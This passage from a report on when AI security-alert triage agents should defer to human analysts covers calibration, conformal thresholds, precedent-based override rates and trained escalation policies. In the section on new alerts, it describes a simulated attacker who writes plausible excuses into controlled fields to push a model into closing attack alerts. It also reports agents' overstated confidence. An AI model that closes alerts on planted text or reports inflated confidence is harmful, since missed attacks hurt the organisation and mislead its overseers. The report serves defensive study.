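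Some models did change their verdict when evidence was missing. When Eilertsen and colleagues skipped the searches and gave the models only the alert and an overview of the logs, Claude 3 Haiku's verdict was "uncertain" in 99% of the attack runs, while Gemma's was "harmless" every time. All these rates come from repeated runs on one noisy attack, with 286 failed logins for a single user, so they measure consistency much better than accuracy across a real alert queue. The models are also small and old by now.

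### High confidence in wrong verdicts

Canale's experiment tested a confidence threshold on more varied attacks, in a simulated company modelled on Google's published infrastructure. Software first grouped weak warnings into alerts. A language model, Gemini 3.1 flash-lite, then closed any alert it called benign with a stated confidence of 0.7 or more. This removed about 90% of the false alarms, but it also closed every alert for 17 of the 39 attacks the software had detected.

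Canale then raised the confidence threshold to 0.9 and stopped the model from closing any alert with a separate risk score of 0.9 or higher. The number of lost attacks fell to 11, while the false alarms reaching analysts rose from 2.7 to 7.3 a day. Canale made both changes at once, so the effect of the higher confidence threshold alone is unknown. But in all 11 lost attacks, the model closed the alerts with a stated confidence of at least 0.9.

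Canale trained a smaller model for the task, but it gave a confidence of 0.9 for every answer because every training example had contained that number. A confidence threshold therefore can't separate the answers that need an analyst from the rest. Canale suggests using the token probability of the verdict instead, calibrated on other alerts, but did not test this.

Lin and colleagues compared agents' stated confidence with a formula that used only the number of steps taken so far. At each step of a task, agents gave the probability that they would eventually succeed. On household tasks in a text simulation, with up to 50 steps, the formula predicted success better than either tested model's stated confidence, because failing runs go on longer. On short question-answering tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro's confidence was better than the step count at ranking successes above failures, but its probabilities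 were much too high. It also answered more questions correctly than an older 32-billion-parameter model (72% against 66%) but had about twice the calibration error, so a more capable agent does not necessarily have more trustworthy confidence.

Agents were overconfident late in a run in all four combinations of model and task. In the last ten steps of the 50-step household task, the two models overstated their chance of success by 42 and 83 percentage points. If alert investigations follow the same pattern, stated confidence is least reliable at the end of a long investigation, when the agent decides whether to close the alert.

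### Calibration on held-out cases

A centre can correct confidence scores that are consistently too high. It takes alerts with known answers that were not used to build the agent, groups them by the agent's confidence and counts how many verdicts in each group were right. If the agent gave 200 verdicts at 90% and 150 were correct, the centre should treat 90% as 75%. Platt scaling fits a smooth curve to such data, and isotonic regression fits a series of steps that never go down.

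Both methods keep cases in the same order, apart from ties, so they can't correct a bad ranking. One of the household agents, Llama-3.1-8B, tended to give its failures higher confidence than its successes. Isotonic regression cut its calibration error to almost zero, but it did so by giving practically every case the same probability, the average success rate, which is useless for choosing which cases to defer.

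Calibration also depends on the share of attacks among the held-out cases. Kisielewicz and colleagues calibrated their models as if half of all requests were attacks. They note that a calibrated confidence of 90% corresponds to about a 0.9% chance of an attack in traffic where one request in 1,000 is an attack. A centre with such traffic that used confidence scores calibrated on a balanced test set would overstate that chance by a factor of 100.

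A study from law shows most clearly how much more a system can decide alone when its confidence is calibrated. In *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction*, Saka (2026) had models predict from the facts of a case whether the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation. Saka asked what share of a balanced sample of 200 cases a system could decide alone if 95% of those decisions had to be right. The share was close to zero with the raw probability from Claude Opus 4.8 and 42% with a calibrated score.

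That comparison overstates the gain from calibration, which is real but much smaller than 42% suggests. The calibrated score came from a simple model of word frequencies, not from Claude, and Saka fitted the correction on the same cases used to produce the result. In a stricter test on 1,000 cases, with separate halves for fitting and testing, the tuned system decided 14% of cases at 96.8% accuracy. The court had found a violation in about 90% of them, so always answering "violation" would have been about 90% accurate.

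### Conformal thresholds

Conformal methods start from the other end. The centre chooses a limit on errors, and past cases determine the threshold. Suppose the agent gives each alert a score for how much it looks like an attack. The centre collects the scores of n past alerts that were real attacks and sorts them from lowest to highest. To close at most a share α of attacks, it sets the threshold at the k-th lowest score, where

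k = ⌊α(n + 1)⌋

and the brackets mean rounding down. With 199 past attacks and a limit of 5%, k is 10, so the agent may close only alerts that score below the tenth-lowest past attack. If a new attack resembles the old ones, it is equally likely to take any of the 200 places in the combined ranking. Its chance of landing below the threshold is 10 in 200, or 5%.

This holds on average for any model, however badly calibrated. But a poor model gives some real attacks very low scores, which push the threshold down until the agent can close almost no requests. Kisielewicz and colleagues add a threshold based on harmless requests. Their rule closes a request if only "harmless" fits its score, raises an alarm if only "attack" fits, and escalates it if both or neither fit.

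Because the limit applies to the share of real attacks missed, setting it requires known attacks. For a limit of 1%, k reaches one only with at least 99 of them. If one alert in 10,000 is an attack, a centre would have to label about 990,000 alerts to find 99. Saka had the same shortage with a related method. Even with 1,000 cases, the system exceeded its error limit for the rarer outcome in 46% of the random splits.

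### When new alerts do not resemble old ones

Calibration works only if past cases represent future ones. The conformal guarantee requires past and future cases to be exchangeable, meaning that they come from the same distribution and their order makes no difference. This requirement is hard to meet in security because attackers look for methods that defenders have not yet seen.

Kisielewicz and colleagues measured the effect by keeping one family of web attacks at a time out of all the data they used for fitting. In one family, path traversal, a request tries to read files on the server outside the website's folder. Across ten training runs, a small language model called ModernBERT put the probability of an attack below 5% for between 37% and 60% of these hidden attacks. A conformal rule meant to close at most 5% of attacks closed 1.2% of the familiar ones but 65% of the path-traversal ones.

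Two commercial models, Jev and Clef, did far better, although they had not been trained on the centre's known attacks. Under the same rule, Jev closed 2% of the path-traversal attacks and Clef closed 9%. Their makers may have trained them on these public attacks, so the result does not show how they would handle completely new ones. It does suggest that using a broader model helps more here than improving the threshold.

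An attacker can also manipulate the score directly. Canale let a simulated attacker write text into fields it controlled, such as a command line or a written justification, and try again after each verdict. Within eight attempts, the attacker got flash-lite to close 56% of the attack cases that the model had not already closed on its own, or 30% under the stricter closing rule. The successful texts were plausible excuses, such as a claim that a team had authorised a debugger for an urgent fix. Some conformal methods account for manipulation by limiting how far an attacker can move the score. *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (2026) notes that such a limit is hard to establish when the score comes from a language model whose workings are hidden.

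Networks also change without any attacker. Canale trained a malware classifier on three months of files and tracked its performance for eleven more. The classifier still ranked malware above harmless files almost perfectly, but a threshold meant to flag 0.1% of harmless files flagged 0.35% in one month and 0.62% in another. A different classifier flagged 0.09% of harmless programs built with familiar developer tools and 30% of those built with tools that were new to it. A new software supplier could cause a similar jump in a centre's queue overnight. The remedy is to recalibrate on recent cases and monitor the escalation rate, which will often change before anyone knows that accuracy has changed.

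### Deferring to a larger model

Confidence signals are more useful when the helper is cheap and always available. In *ReDAct* (Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues, 2026), a small language model proposes each action, and if its token probabilities show too much uncertainty, a larger model makes the decision instead of a person. *ReDAct* set the uncertainty threshold on 100 practice runs so that the agent would call the larger model about five times per run.

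On simulated household tasks, the small model Qwen3-80B succeeded 68% of the time alone and 81% with help from GPT-5.2 on about 15% of its steps. GPT-5.2 alone succeeded 78% of the time. Asking for help at random moments raised Qwen3-80B's success rate to 77%, so most of the improvement came from having help at all and less from choosing when to ask. Piatrashyn and colleagues also found that probabilities from the chosen action predicted mistakes better than probabilities from the reasoning before it. An agent that handles security alerts should therefore probably measure uncertainty on its verdict rather than on the report that precedes it.

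### Facts the agent has never been told

A larger model may reason better about a login, but it has no more information about the security operations centre than a smaller one. Suppose an administrator runs a remote-control tool on twenty servers every Sunday night. Written policy forbids this, but the team has tolerated it for years, and nobody has recorded the exception anywhere the agent can search. Intruders use the same tool in the same way. An analyst who knows about the exception closes the alert in seconds, but the agent labels the activity an attack with 97% confidence. Ten repeated investigations and four classifiers trained on the same fields give the same answer.

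An "uncertain" verdict helps only if the agent can tell that it is missing information. It may notice that it cannot open the travel bookings, because it has reason to look for them, but it has no reason to look for an unwritten exception. Calibrating the agent on the centre's own alerts would lower its confidence on all alerts about this tool, including those caused by intruders. Without the missing fact, it still could not distinguish the administrator's Sunday alerts from the rest.

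The same gap can also cause the agent to miss a case that should go to a person. For example, the team might tolerate the habit on file servers but have agreed that nobody may use the tool on the payroll server. An agent that has learned only that this administrator is harmless will close the payroll alert with as much confidence as on any other Sunday. The only record of the agreement may be a ticket from last spring in which an analyst overruled the same verdict and explained why.

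## How can past responses to similar incidents show that a person is needed?

An analyst who remembered last spring's ticket would know not to close the payroll alert. An agent can use the same ticket if it searches for similar cases before acting. With enough of these cases, it can also estimate p, the chance that its verdict is wrong, from how often analysts overruled it on them, without relying on its own stated confidence.

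### From closed cases to an override rate

When a case closes, the centre stores it as a dated precedent, with the agent's verdict and the analyst's response. L2DHF keeps a similar store of alerts that analysts have validated. When a new alert arrives, the agent investigates and reaches a provisional verdict. Ordinary code then describes the new case in the same terms as the stored ones and retrieves the nearest precedents in which the agent gave the same verdict. Precedents with other verdicts would distort the estimate, because an agent may be reliable when it reports an attack but unreliable when it calls something harmless.

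The override rate is the share of these precedents on which the analyst overruled the agent, with closer precedents counting for more:

p̂ = Σ wᵢoᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Here oᵢ is 1 if the analyst overruled the agent on precedent i and 0 otherwise. The weight wᵢ lies between 0 and 1 and is higher for more similar cases.

Suppose the agent is about to close the payroll alert and finds 41 precedents in which it called the remote-control tool harmless. In 40 of them, the tool ran on file servers and analysts agreed. In the other, the tool ran on the payroll server and the analyst overruled the agent. If every precedent has a weight of 1, the override rate is 1/41, or 2.4%. If the file-server cases have a weight of only 0.1 because the machine is different, the rate is 1/(4 + 1), or 20%. A centre with a 1% threshold for the override rate would defer under both weightings, but a centre with a 10% threshold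 would close the alert under the first and defer under the second.

Chen, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Root Cause Analysis via Large Language Models for Cloud Incidents*, give a formula that could supply the weights. They designed it for faults in Microsoft's email service:

w = 1/(1 + d) × e^(−αt)

The distance d measures how different the two incidents' descriptions are, t is the number of days between them, and α sets how quickly an incident's weight falls with age. An identical incident from today has a weight of 1. Chen and colleagues used the formula to choose five past incidents, each with a different kind of cause, as examples for a language model. That variety helps a model compare explanations, but it would distort an override rate calculated from those incidents, because a cause seen 200 times would count no more than a cause seen once.

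The override rate alone is not enough for a decision, because it is zero whether there have been three precedents without an override or 300. A cautious centre would instead defer when an upper bound on the rate exceeds its threshold, R/E. The sum of the weights can serve as a rough count of precedents when calculating the bound, which then rises if precedents are few or distant. This is a rule of thumb, since a similarity score is not a fraction of an observation.

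Conflicting precedents raise both the estimate and the bound. If analysts closed five of ten nearly identical cases and escalated the other five, the stored description probably lacks whatever they based their decisions on. More precedents of the same kind won't help. An analyst should decide the new case and record the detail that settled it.

### What 50 clean precedents prove

Suppose analysts reviewed 50 similar alerts that the agent called harmless, and none was a real threat. If the true threat rate is p, the chance of n clean cases in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%, which is

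p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Precedents, all clean | 95% upper bound on the threat rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

After 50 clean precedents, the threat rate could still be as high as 5.8%. If an error costs $2,000, the expected loss at that rate would be $116 per closed alert, compared with $20 for a review. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes 299 clean precedents, or 473 if one of them was a real threat. If the 50 precedents are distant and each has a weight of only 0.1, they count as five, and the threat rate could be as high as 45%.

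The low rate of attacks makes a clean record even less informative. Ndichu and colleagues cite a rate of one attack in 10,000 alerts. At that rate, a random set of 50 alerts would contain no attacks 99.5% of the time, so 50 clean precedents hardly distinguish a safe kind of alert from an average one. It would take about 30,000 clean precedents to show that a kind of alert is safer than average.

The calculation also assumes that each precedent is separate evidence. But when one analyst closes fifty alerts from one backup job together on one night, those alerts are closer to one precedent than to fifty.

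The 95% upper bound may be too strict for minor harms, because the break-even rule uses the best estimate of p rather than the worst plausible value. One simple estimate adds one imaginary override and one imaginary agreement to the record. It gives 1/52, or 1.9%, after 50 precedents with no overrides, and falls to 1% after 98. A centre could use this estimate for junk email and the upper bound for alerts where a missed attack would be serious.

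### What "similar" can mean

Past alerts from the same detection rule are the easiest precedents to find, because they accumulate quickly and a database query can retrieve them without AI. But Chen and colleagues note that incidents of the same alert type can have different causes despite similar symptoms. The rule for the remote-control tool fires for both administrators and intruders, so its overall record mostly reflects how often administrators use the tool.

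Precedents from the same user or machine capture local habits, such as the administrator's Sunday routine, but relying on them is dangerous when checking whether someone has stolen an account. If an intruder signs in as an employee with 50 harmless trips on record, all 50 count as precedents for the intruder's sign-in. The comparison needs to include something the intruder is less likely to share with the employee, such as the device or what the account did after signing in.

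A third approach is to compare the events leading up to each alert. *DEEPCASE* (van Ede, Aghakhani and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that looks at up to ten earlier events on the same machine within a day. A neural network learns which of those events help predict the latest one, so unrelated activity counts for less. The system groups similar sequences into clusters, and an analyst labels a sample from each. If a later sequence is close to a labelled cluster, it gets that cluster's label. Otherwise, it goes to a person.

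Van Ede and colleagues tested DeepCASE on 10.5 million events from 20 organisations, using existing labels in place of live analysts. After one month of labelling, the system classified 86.72% of the later sequences automatically. It gave 47 of them, fewer than 0.001%, too low a risk level. Of these, 35 received the lowest level, which analysts would not see. Most of the other 12 errors occurred because the earlier sequences came from machines that mattered less to the business. The payroll alert has the same problem. Van Ede and colleagues suggest sending even low-risk sequences from vital machines to a person.

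Similar cases can also conflict. Of their 1,642 clusters, 238 contained more than one risk level, and these held about a third of all clustered sequences. Checking ten sequences from a mixed cluster gave an 85% chance of noticing the mixture or finding the cluster's highest risk level. Raising that chance to 99% took 262 checks, close to the 299 clean precedents needed for a 1% bound.

Software can also compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers computed so that similar texts or incidents get similar numbers. This can match tickets that describe the same behaviour in different words. But two long reports that differ only in the name of a server will probably have nearly the same embedding, even if the right decision depends on which server it is. Software that matches text should therefore also check a few facts exactly, such as the machine's role.

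### Five similar incidents from Microsoft

*AI-Driven Guided Response for Security Operation Centers with Microsoft Copilot for Security* (Freitas and Gharib, 2024) describes Copilot Guided Response, a commercial system that shows analysts up to five similar incidents from the same organisation's last 180 days. It first looks for incidents raised by exactly the same set of detectors. If it finds fewer than five, it adds incidents whose embeddings have a cosine similarity of at least 0.9, where 1 means the embeddings point in the same direction. It breaks ties by choosing the more recent incident.

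Microsoft's security researchers checked one suggestion for each of 1,000 incidents and judged 94% of them relevant and 2% dissimilar. The suggestions were weaker for small organisations, which have little history, and for incidents with hundreds of alerts, which are rare. This is good evidence that the search finds related incidents, but the researchers did not test whether those incidents predict when an analyst will overrule a verdict.

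Two design choices would make the five incidents a poor basis for that prediction. Among exact matches, the system prefers incidents with the same triage recommendation as the new one, so it shows contradictory precedents only when fewer than five agree. It also stores at most five incidents for each combination of detectors and triage grade. If analysts had graded 2,000 incidents with the same detectors harmless and five malicious, the store would contain five of each. Both choices are reasonable for showing examples to an analyst, but a centre has to count all its closed cases to calculate an override rate.

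### When nothing matches

A nearest-neighbour search always returns a past incident, even if it barely resembles the new one. The policy therefore needs a minimum similarity, and it should defer to an analyst when no precedent meets that minimum. In that case, there is no override rate to compare with the threshold, and the policy must not treat the missing rate as zero.

Chen and colleagues found that 163 of 653 incidents in one year (25%) had a new kind of cause. Their prompt gives the language model an "unseen incident" option, so the model does not have to choose a cause from the retrieved past incidents.

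*On the Effect of Ruleset Tuning and Data Imbalance* (Teuwen, Baggen and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest test of deferring unfamiliar alerts. The researchers ran DeepCASE on 24.5 million alerts from a centre that monitors an educational institution. No real incidents occurred in that period, so they added traffic from ten successful attacks, which produced 616 alerts. DeepCASE left 99.2% of the attack alerts unclassified, labelled about three harmless and recognised about two. It failed almost completely as a classifier, but deferring the alerts it left unclassified would have sent nearly every attack alert to a person.

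DeepCASE also left about 104,000 harmless alerts unclassified, roughly 170 for every attack alert. These were only 0.5% of the harmless alerts, but few centres could review so many.

Teuwen and colleagues then removed alerts from noisy detection rules, as the centre's engineers do in practice. With the strictest filter, DeepCASE recognised 72% of the attack alerts, left the other 28% for a person and labelled none harmless. The number of unclassified harmless alerts fell to about 12,000. The 72% is probably inflated, because the researchers had copied some attack alerts from the test data into the training data. Still, a centre that wants to send every unfamiliar alert to an analyst should probably fix its noisiest rules first.

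Sending unfamiliar cases to a person also makes some attempts to disguise an attack less effective. When van Ede and colleagues replaced half of the events preceding each alert with random ones, the share of sequences sent to a person rose from 20% to 36%. An attacker who knows the clusters could instead imitate a harmless sequence, which the researchers estimated was possible for about 6% of clusters.

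### Why precedents age

A past decision can stop being a good guide even if the analyst was right at the time. The company may move its remote-access service to new addresses, the administrator may change jobs, or the team may withdraw an exception. Engineers may rewrite the detection rule, so the same rule name covers different behaviour.

How fast precedents should lose weight depends on what they record. Chen and colleagues found that about 94% of recurring faults came back within 20 days, and they set α to 0.3, so a precedent loses half its weight every 2.3 days and keeps about 0.25% of it after 20 days. This setting suits outages that keep returning until someone fixes them, but it would be bad for the payroll ticket, which would have almost no weight within a month even though the agreement behind it still applied.

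A short memory also makes it hard to collect enough precedents. To collect 299 in 30 days, a centre would need to close about ten similar cases every day. Over 180 days it would need fewer than two a day, but the older cases would be less reliable. There may never be enough recent precedents to justify closing rare kinds of alert automatically, and an analyst will have to keep reviewing them.

One solution is to give routine agreements less weight as they age, but keep an override that records a lasting reason until someone withdraws it. The payroll ticket would then still apply, while last year's harmless logins would gradually stop counting.

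New precedents also need to replace old ones. In a test by van Ede and colleagues, DeepCASE covered 87.4% of events without updates, 93.3% with monthly updates and 94.2% with daily ones. Monthly updates therefore gave most of the benefit. The improvement came from newly labelled clusters, not from a more confident neural network.

### How Elastic uses its closed cases

Elastic, which sells security software, describes how its own security operations centre uses precedents every day. Its first triage agents looked only at the current alert and the logs. Their verdicts matched the analysts' about 60% of the time. Analysts stopped reading the agents' summaries because checking a wrong one took longer than doing the triage themselves.

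Elastic then added a lookup that runs before any agent reaches a verdict. A fixed database query finds cases from the last 30 days that came from the same detection rule and that analysts have closed. Elastic uses a query instead of an agent because the search is predictable, and a query is faster and cheaper.

For each case, the software records the agent's verdict and confidence. To close the case, the analyst must choose a reason, such as a false positive, and can add a summary of the activity. The analyst can also mark the AI as incorrect and explain why. Even if nobody uses that option, Elastic can measure disagreement by comparing the agent's verdict with the analyst's closing reason.

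An agent called Pattern Finder reads these cases together with the new alert, the rule's investigation guide and details about the employee. It is instructed to treat the analyst's closing reason as the truth and to check whether the AI is usually correct on this type of case. It looks for repeated users, addresses and machines, and it links to any earlier case with identical activity. It reports what percentage of the last 50 cases were harmless, whether the pattern is rare or common, and whether the severity should change. It has no tools and cannot run searches, which makes it faster and limits what an attacker could do by hiding instructions in an alert.

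A second agent follows the investigation guide, searches for more evidence, and gives a verdict, stating how confident it is. It must also report whether the new alert matches or contradicts the earlier pattern. A third agent briefly summarizes the results for the analyst.

After these changes, the agents' verdicts matched the analysts' closing reasons 92% of the time. Elastic did not switch models, so the added context plausibly explains the increase. But Elastic added the investigation guides, the employee data and the past cases at the same time, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from the past cases. Elastic was also reporting on its own product, and it measured agreement with analysts, who may be swayed by the verdict they see.

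At Elastic, a person still closes the cases. An analyst can press a button in Slack that assigns the case, fills in the notes and closes it with the AI's verdict marked correct. If the remaining 8% of verdicts are errors costing $2,000 each, closing every case without review would cost an average of $160 per case, so a review that takes seconds is easily worth it. The button was added after the other changes and may not explain the rise to 92%. It could still affect future precedents, because agreeing takes one click and the software writes notes that Pattern Finder may later treat as the analyst's own.

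Elastic gives the example of a rule that fired 50 times, with 48 false positives. This history is useful background for a verdict, but it is not an override rate. If the agent correctly called the other two cases threats, its override rate is zero. If it called them harmless, its override rate is 4%, with an upper bound of about 12%. Code should count these cases separately for each verdict, because a language model reading 50 records can miscount them.

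The improvement also makes Elastic's older precedents misleading. Analysts disagreed with the first agents on about 40% of cases and with the new ones on 8%, so an override rate based on the old verdicts would make the new agents defer far too often. The analysts' past decisions may still be valid. A centre that changes its agent can run the new version on old alerts and compare its verdicts with those decisions, if it saved the evidence available at the time.

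### Checking a precedent against the present

Even a recent and closely matching incident may have had a different cause from the current one. *Diviner* (Ghosh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that investigates faults in Meta's infrastructure. The agent can use a past incident to suggest a cause or a test, but it must treat the suggestion as a hypothesis and check it with live tools before including it in a conclusion.

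Diviner stores each reviewed incident as a short summary, with separate embeddings for its context, symptoms, cause and remedy. A search on symptoms can therefore find incidents that looked alike but had different causes, and a long report cannot dominate the match. This would be useful for deferral, because the agent needs to know how often cases that looked like the current one ended differently. The system also filters or reranks results using facts such as the affected service. If a precedent proves misleading, engineers can narrow the cases it applies to or retire it.

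For the Singapore login, the agent might find 30 precedents in which the employee's traffic exited the company's remote-access network there. Those cases suggest checking whether the new address belongs to that network today and whether the device is the employee's. If both are true, the precedents support closing the alert. If the address belongs to an unknown hosting company, the precedents no longer apply, however similar the logins look.

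Diviner also distinguishes a search that worked and found nothing from a search that failed. An empty result can count against a hypothesis only for the place and period searched, and a timeout or refused request cannot count against it. These rules might have helped the agents that Tsegai and colleagues tested, which dismissed attacks after empty searches.

In cases with a reviewed outcome, Diviner found the exact cause 45% of the time and a useful direction 60% of the time. Ghosh and colleagues compared it with the same language model working without Diviner's stored knowledge and controls, and Diviner scored 11 percentage points higher on finding the exact cause (95% confidence interval, 3 to 20 points). The comparison tested the whole system, so it does not isolate the value of checking precedents. The incidents were also infrastructure faults, which are not disguised as harmless activity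 the way attacks are.

The case for live checks is probably stronger in security for that reason. A check takes the agent a few seconds, while an unchecked precedent lets an intruder benefit from someone else's clean record. If the list of remote-access addresses is unavailable, the agent cannot confirm that the precedents apply, and it should send the login to an analyst.

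## How can an escalation policy be trained on analysts' decisions?

An override rate depends on choices made by hand, such as how similar two alerts must be and how fast a precedent loses weight. A security operations centre with enough closed cases can train a model to make those choices. In supervised learning, the model learns to predict what an analyst would do with each alert. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries deferring or not deferring, receives a numerical reward and gradually favours the actions that bring the highest rewards. The evidence for supervised learning is much better, because a company has used it on millions of live alerts.

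### Predicting the analyst's decision

Sophos monitors many customers' systems. When its analysts think an alert deserves more work, they add it to an investigation, which goes to the customer. They close other alerts as harmless. *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* (Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette, 2025) describes a model trained on these decisions to estimate the probability that an analyst would add a new alert to an investigation. AACT closes alerts whose probability is below a threshold and ranks the rest for analysts.

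If the analyst's decision counts as correct, this probability is p, the chance that closing the alert would be a mistake. A centre could therefore use R/E as the threshold if the model is calibrated. Sophos instead chooses the threshold based on how many misses it can accept.

Most of the model's inputs are rates calculated from earlier decisions. For each category of alert, AACT calculates

investigation rate = alerts added to an investigation / alerts resolved

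over the last day, week and month, both for the customer concerned and for all customers. It calculates similar rates for how often analysts finally labelled the alerts malicious. It also calculates both rates for every user, machine or other entity named in the alert and keeps the highest, since one recently suspicious account is reason enough to look. Other inputs include the time since this kind of alert last appeared and the number of entities involved. A category usually corresponds to one detection rule, and six months of data contained 4,002 of them.

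For example, suppose analysts investigated only 2 of a customer's last 40 impossible-traveller logins, a rate of 5%. If they investigated the only alert about this account yesterday, the account's one-day rate is 100%. A simple average would hide the difference between the two rates. AACT uses gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones. This model can learn that a recent investigation of the account matters more than the month's low investigation rate for impossible-traveller logins.

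The model takes as input counts of analysts' recent decisions about an address, but not the address itself. Its assessment of an address can therefore change from harmless to suspicious and back without retraining. The counts include each new decision within about five minutes.

AACT is weak on new kinds of alert. If a category has no resolved alerts, AACT sets its investigation rate to zero, the same value as for a category that analysts always close. The model can partly compensate because it also receives the time since the category last appeared, but Turcotte and colleagues acknowledge that a statistical prior would be more principled. *CORTEX* (2025) criticizes purely statistical triage models more broadly, arguing that they can fail on new patterns and need large histories that someone keeps up to date.

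### Six months at Sophos

Turcotte and colleagues first tested the method on past alerts. They removed those that AACT had already closed, so that it would not learn from its own decisions. Analysts had investigated 34% of the remaining 474,034 alerts. They always trained the model on earlier alerts and tested it on later ones. With a threshold of 50%, the model found 78% of the alerts that analysts had investigated. With a much lower threshold, it could remove 34% of the alerts while missing 1.5% of those that deserved investigation.

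In a comparison on a public dataset from simulated networks, AACT missed 9% of the malicious alerts and DeepCASE missed 33%. But the comparison counted a miss whenever DeepCASE declined to classify an alert, and three quarters of the alerts it declined were malicious. Among the alerts it classified, DeepCASE missed only about 7%. A centre that sent the unclassified alerts to analysts would therefore have missed fewer attacks with DeepCASE than with AACT, but its analysts would have had more alerts to review.

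Over six months of live use, AACT processed about 3.1 million alerts and closed 61% of them, with a false-negative rate of 1.36%. To measure that rate, Sophos sent analysts a sample of the alerts that AACT would otherwise have closed, with an equal share from each category.

In the six-month dataset, analysts investigated about 13% of all alerts. If the same share of the live alerts deserved investigation, a rate of 1.36% means AACT wrongly closed about 5,700 alerts, or nearly 220 a week across all customers. Turcotte and colleagues put the number at less than one a week per customer. In all but two cases, the same security event also produced another alert that AACT handled correctly. The researchers trace both exceptions to alerts that analysts had mislabelled.

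This is the strongest evidence that a policy trained on analysts' decisions can work in practice, though Sophos was evaluating its own system. The false-negative rate measures disagreement with analysts, so if AACT closes an attack that the analyst would also have closed, it does not count as a miss. Because the sample gives rare categories as much weight as common ones, its raw error rate could differ from the rate in the whole queue.

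AACT uses one score and one threshold, so it sends analysts both alerts that look malicious and alerts with uncertain classifications, without distinguishing between them. Reinforcement learning studies have more often addressed deferral directly.

### Learning who should act next

Straitouri, Singla and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Algorithmic Triage*, studied tasks in which each decision affects the next. Their example was a simulated car on a three-lane road. At every step, a triage policy gave control to a machine or a simulated human driver. Driving onto grass added 2 penalty points, hitting stones added 4 and coming dangerously close to another car added 10. The aim was to finish 20 steps with the fewest penalty points.

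In the first stage of training, the machine and the triage policy learned from recordings of the human driving alone, which is safe because the machine isn't driving. In the second stage, they learned while the human and the machine shared control, because people may drive differently when control switches back and forth.

In one scenario, the human failed to detect cars and the machine failed to detect grass. The trained combination did better than either alone. In another, the policy was penalized for giving the machine control, to represent a driver who wanted to stay in charge. The machine's share of the driving fell from about 45% to 25%, and the policy gave it control mainly to avoid danger.

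In the third scenario, which is the most relevant to security, the simulated human driver failed to notice cars for one step after taking over. A method that kept training the machine during shared driving learned to avoid badly timed handovers and did better than a method that kept the machine fixed, though the two performed about equally well in the other scenarios. An analyst who receives a half-finished investigation may also miss something at first, and the training data would not show this if it included only cases that analysts handled from the start. The simulated drivers followed simple rules, so the experiment shows that the method can adapt to such a lapse but doesn't measure how often real people have one.

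### How L2DHF describes an alert

*Adaptive alert prioritisation in security operations centres via learning to defer* (Jalalvand, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) applies reinforcement learning to security alerts. Its system, Learning to Defer with Human Feedback (L2DHF), gives each alert a priority of critical, high, medium, low or normal (harmless).

Four classifiers first vote on an alert's priority. The system then checks a store of alerts that an analyst has already validated. If it finds an identical alert, it uses the analyst's priority. Otherwise, a deferral agent decides whether to accept the classifiers' priority or send the alert to the analyst. The analyst's answer goes into the store and determines the agent's reward.

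The agent receives the alert as a short list of numbers, called a state vector. Priorities run from 0 for normal to 4 for critical, and 10 means unknown.

| Part of the vector | How the system fills it in | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted priority | The classifiers' answer | 4 (critical) |
| One number per alert feature | The priority of stored alerts with the same value for that feature, or 10 if there are none or they have several priorities | 4, 3, …, 3 |
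| Nearest group | The priority group whose stored alerts are closest on average, or 10 if groups tie | 2 (medium) |
| Analyst's answer | 10 until an analyst assigns a priority | 10 |

In this example, the classifiers label the alert critical, but most of the evidence from validated alerts points to high or medium. The agent can learn that this kind of disagreement often means the classifiers are wrong. Jalalvand and colleagues used 12 features for one dataset and six for the other, so the vectors have 15 and nine numbers, respectively.

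The vector leaves out information that would be useful for deferral. It includes the priorities that analysts chose for similar alerts, but not how often analysts overruled the classifiers on those alerts or how many there were, so one matching alert can produce the same number as 1,000. It also omits how much of the analyst's time is left, so the agent can't become more selective as the hour runs out.

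In *Risk-sensitive decision-making in security operations center alert escalation under resource constraints*, Kovtun, Huralnyk and colleagues criticise AACT and learning-to-defer systems for ignoring the queue that their decisions create. Their model bases each decision on the queue's length, among other facts. In simulations using the same two datasets as L2DHF, the queue was close to overload 12% to 14% of the time, and was then roughly 1.3 to 1.4 times as long. L2DHF does limit the analyst's working time, but alerts that don't fit within it keep the priority the classifiers gave them.

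### What the reward implies

The agent receives a reward of 0 when it accepts the classifiers' priority. If it defers and the analyst confirms that priority, it loses 5. If it defers and the analyst corrects the priority, it gains between 1 and 9, depending on the correct priority.

Let p be the chance that the classifiers are wrong and b the reward for catching the error. The expected reward for deferring is

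p × b − (1 − p) × 5.

This is greater than zero, the reward for accepting, when

p > 5 / (5 + b).

| Correct priority | Reward for catching an error (b) | Defer if the chance of error exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 9 | 5/14, or 36% |
| High | 7 | 5/12, or 42% |
| Medium | 5 | 5/10, or 50% |
| Low | 3 | 5/8, or 63% |
| Normal | 1 | 5/6, or 83% |

These thresholds are based only on the immediate reward for a single decision. The agent also counts expected later rewards at a discount, which could shift the thresholds. Because it doesn't know the correct priority in advance, it has to learn an average over the likely ones. Suppose the classifiers label an alert normal and there is a 40% chance that they are wrong. Deferring has an expected reward of 0.6 if the error would be a missed critical alert, but −1 if it would be a missed medium alert, in which case the agent should accept the label.

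The agent receives a reward of 0 whenever it accepts the classifiers' label, even if they have labelled an attack normal. An agent that never deferred would therefore score 0 however many attacks it let through. This design has a practical advantage, because no analyst looks at accepted alerts and the centre may never learn whether those decisions were right.

For a single decision, the reward for catching an error can replace the missing penalty. The thresholds would be the same with a penalty of 5 for every review and 14 for an uncorrected error on a critical alert. But this treats such an error as only 2.8 times as bad as a review, which is equivalent to 56 dollars if a review costs 20 dollars. Under the earlier assumption that an error costs 2,000 dollars, the threshold would be 1%, and the reward for catching an error on a critical alert would have to be 495 instead of 9.

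With the rewards that Jalalvand and colleagues chose, the agent should accept a lower priority for an alert even when there is a 30% chance that the alert is critical. They note that a centre can change these rewards and argue that they didn't need to tune them to compare methods. Leaving the rewards untuned is reasonable for a first experiment, but no centre should copy them.

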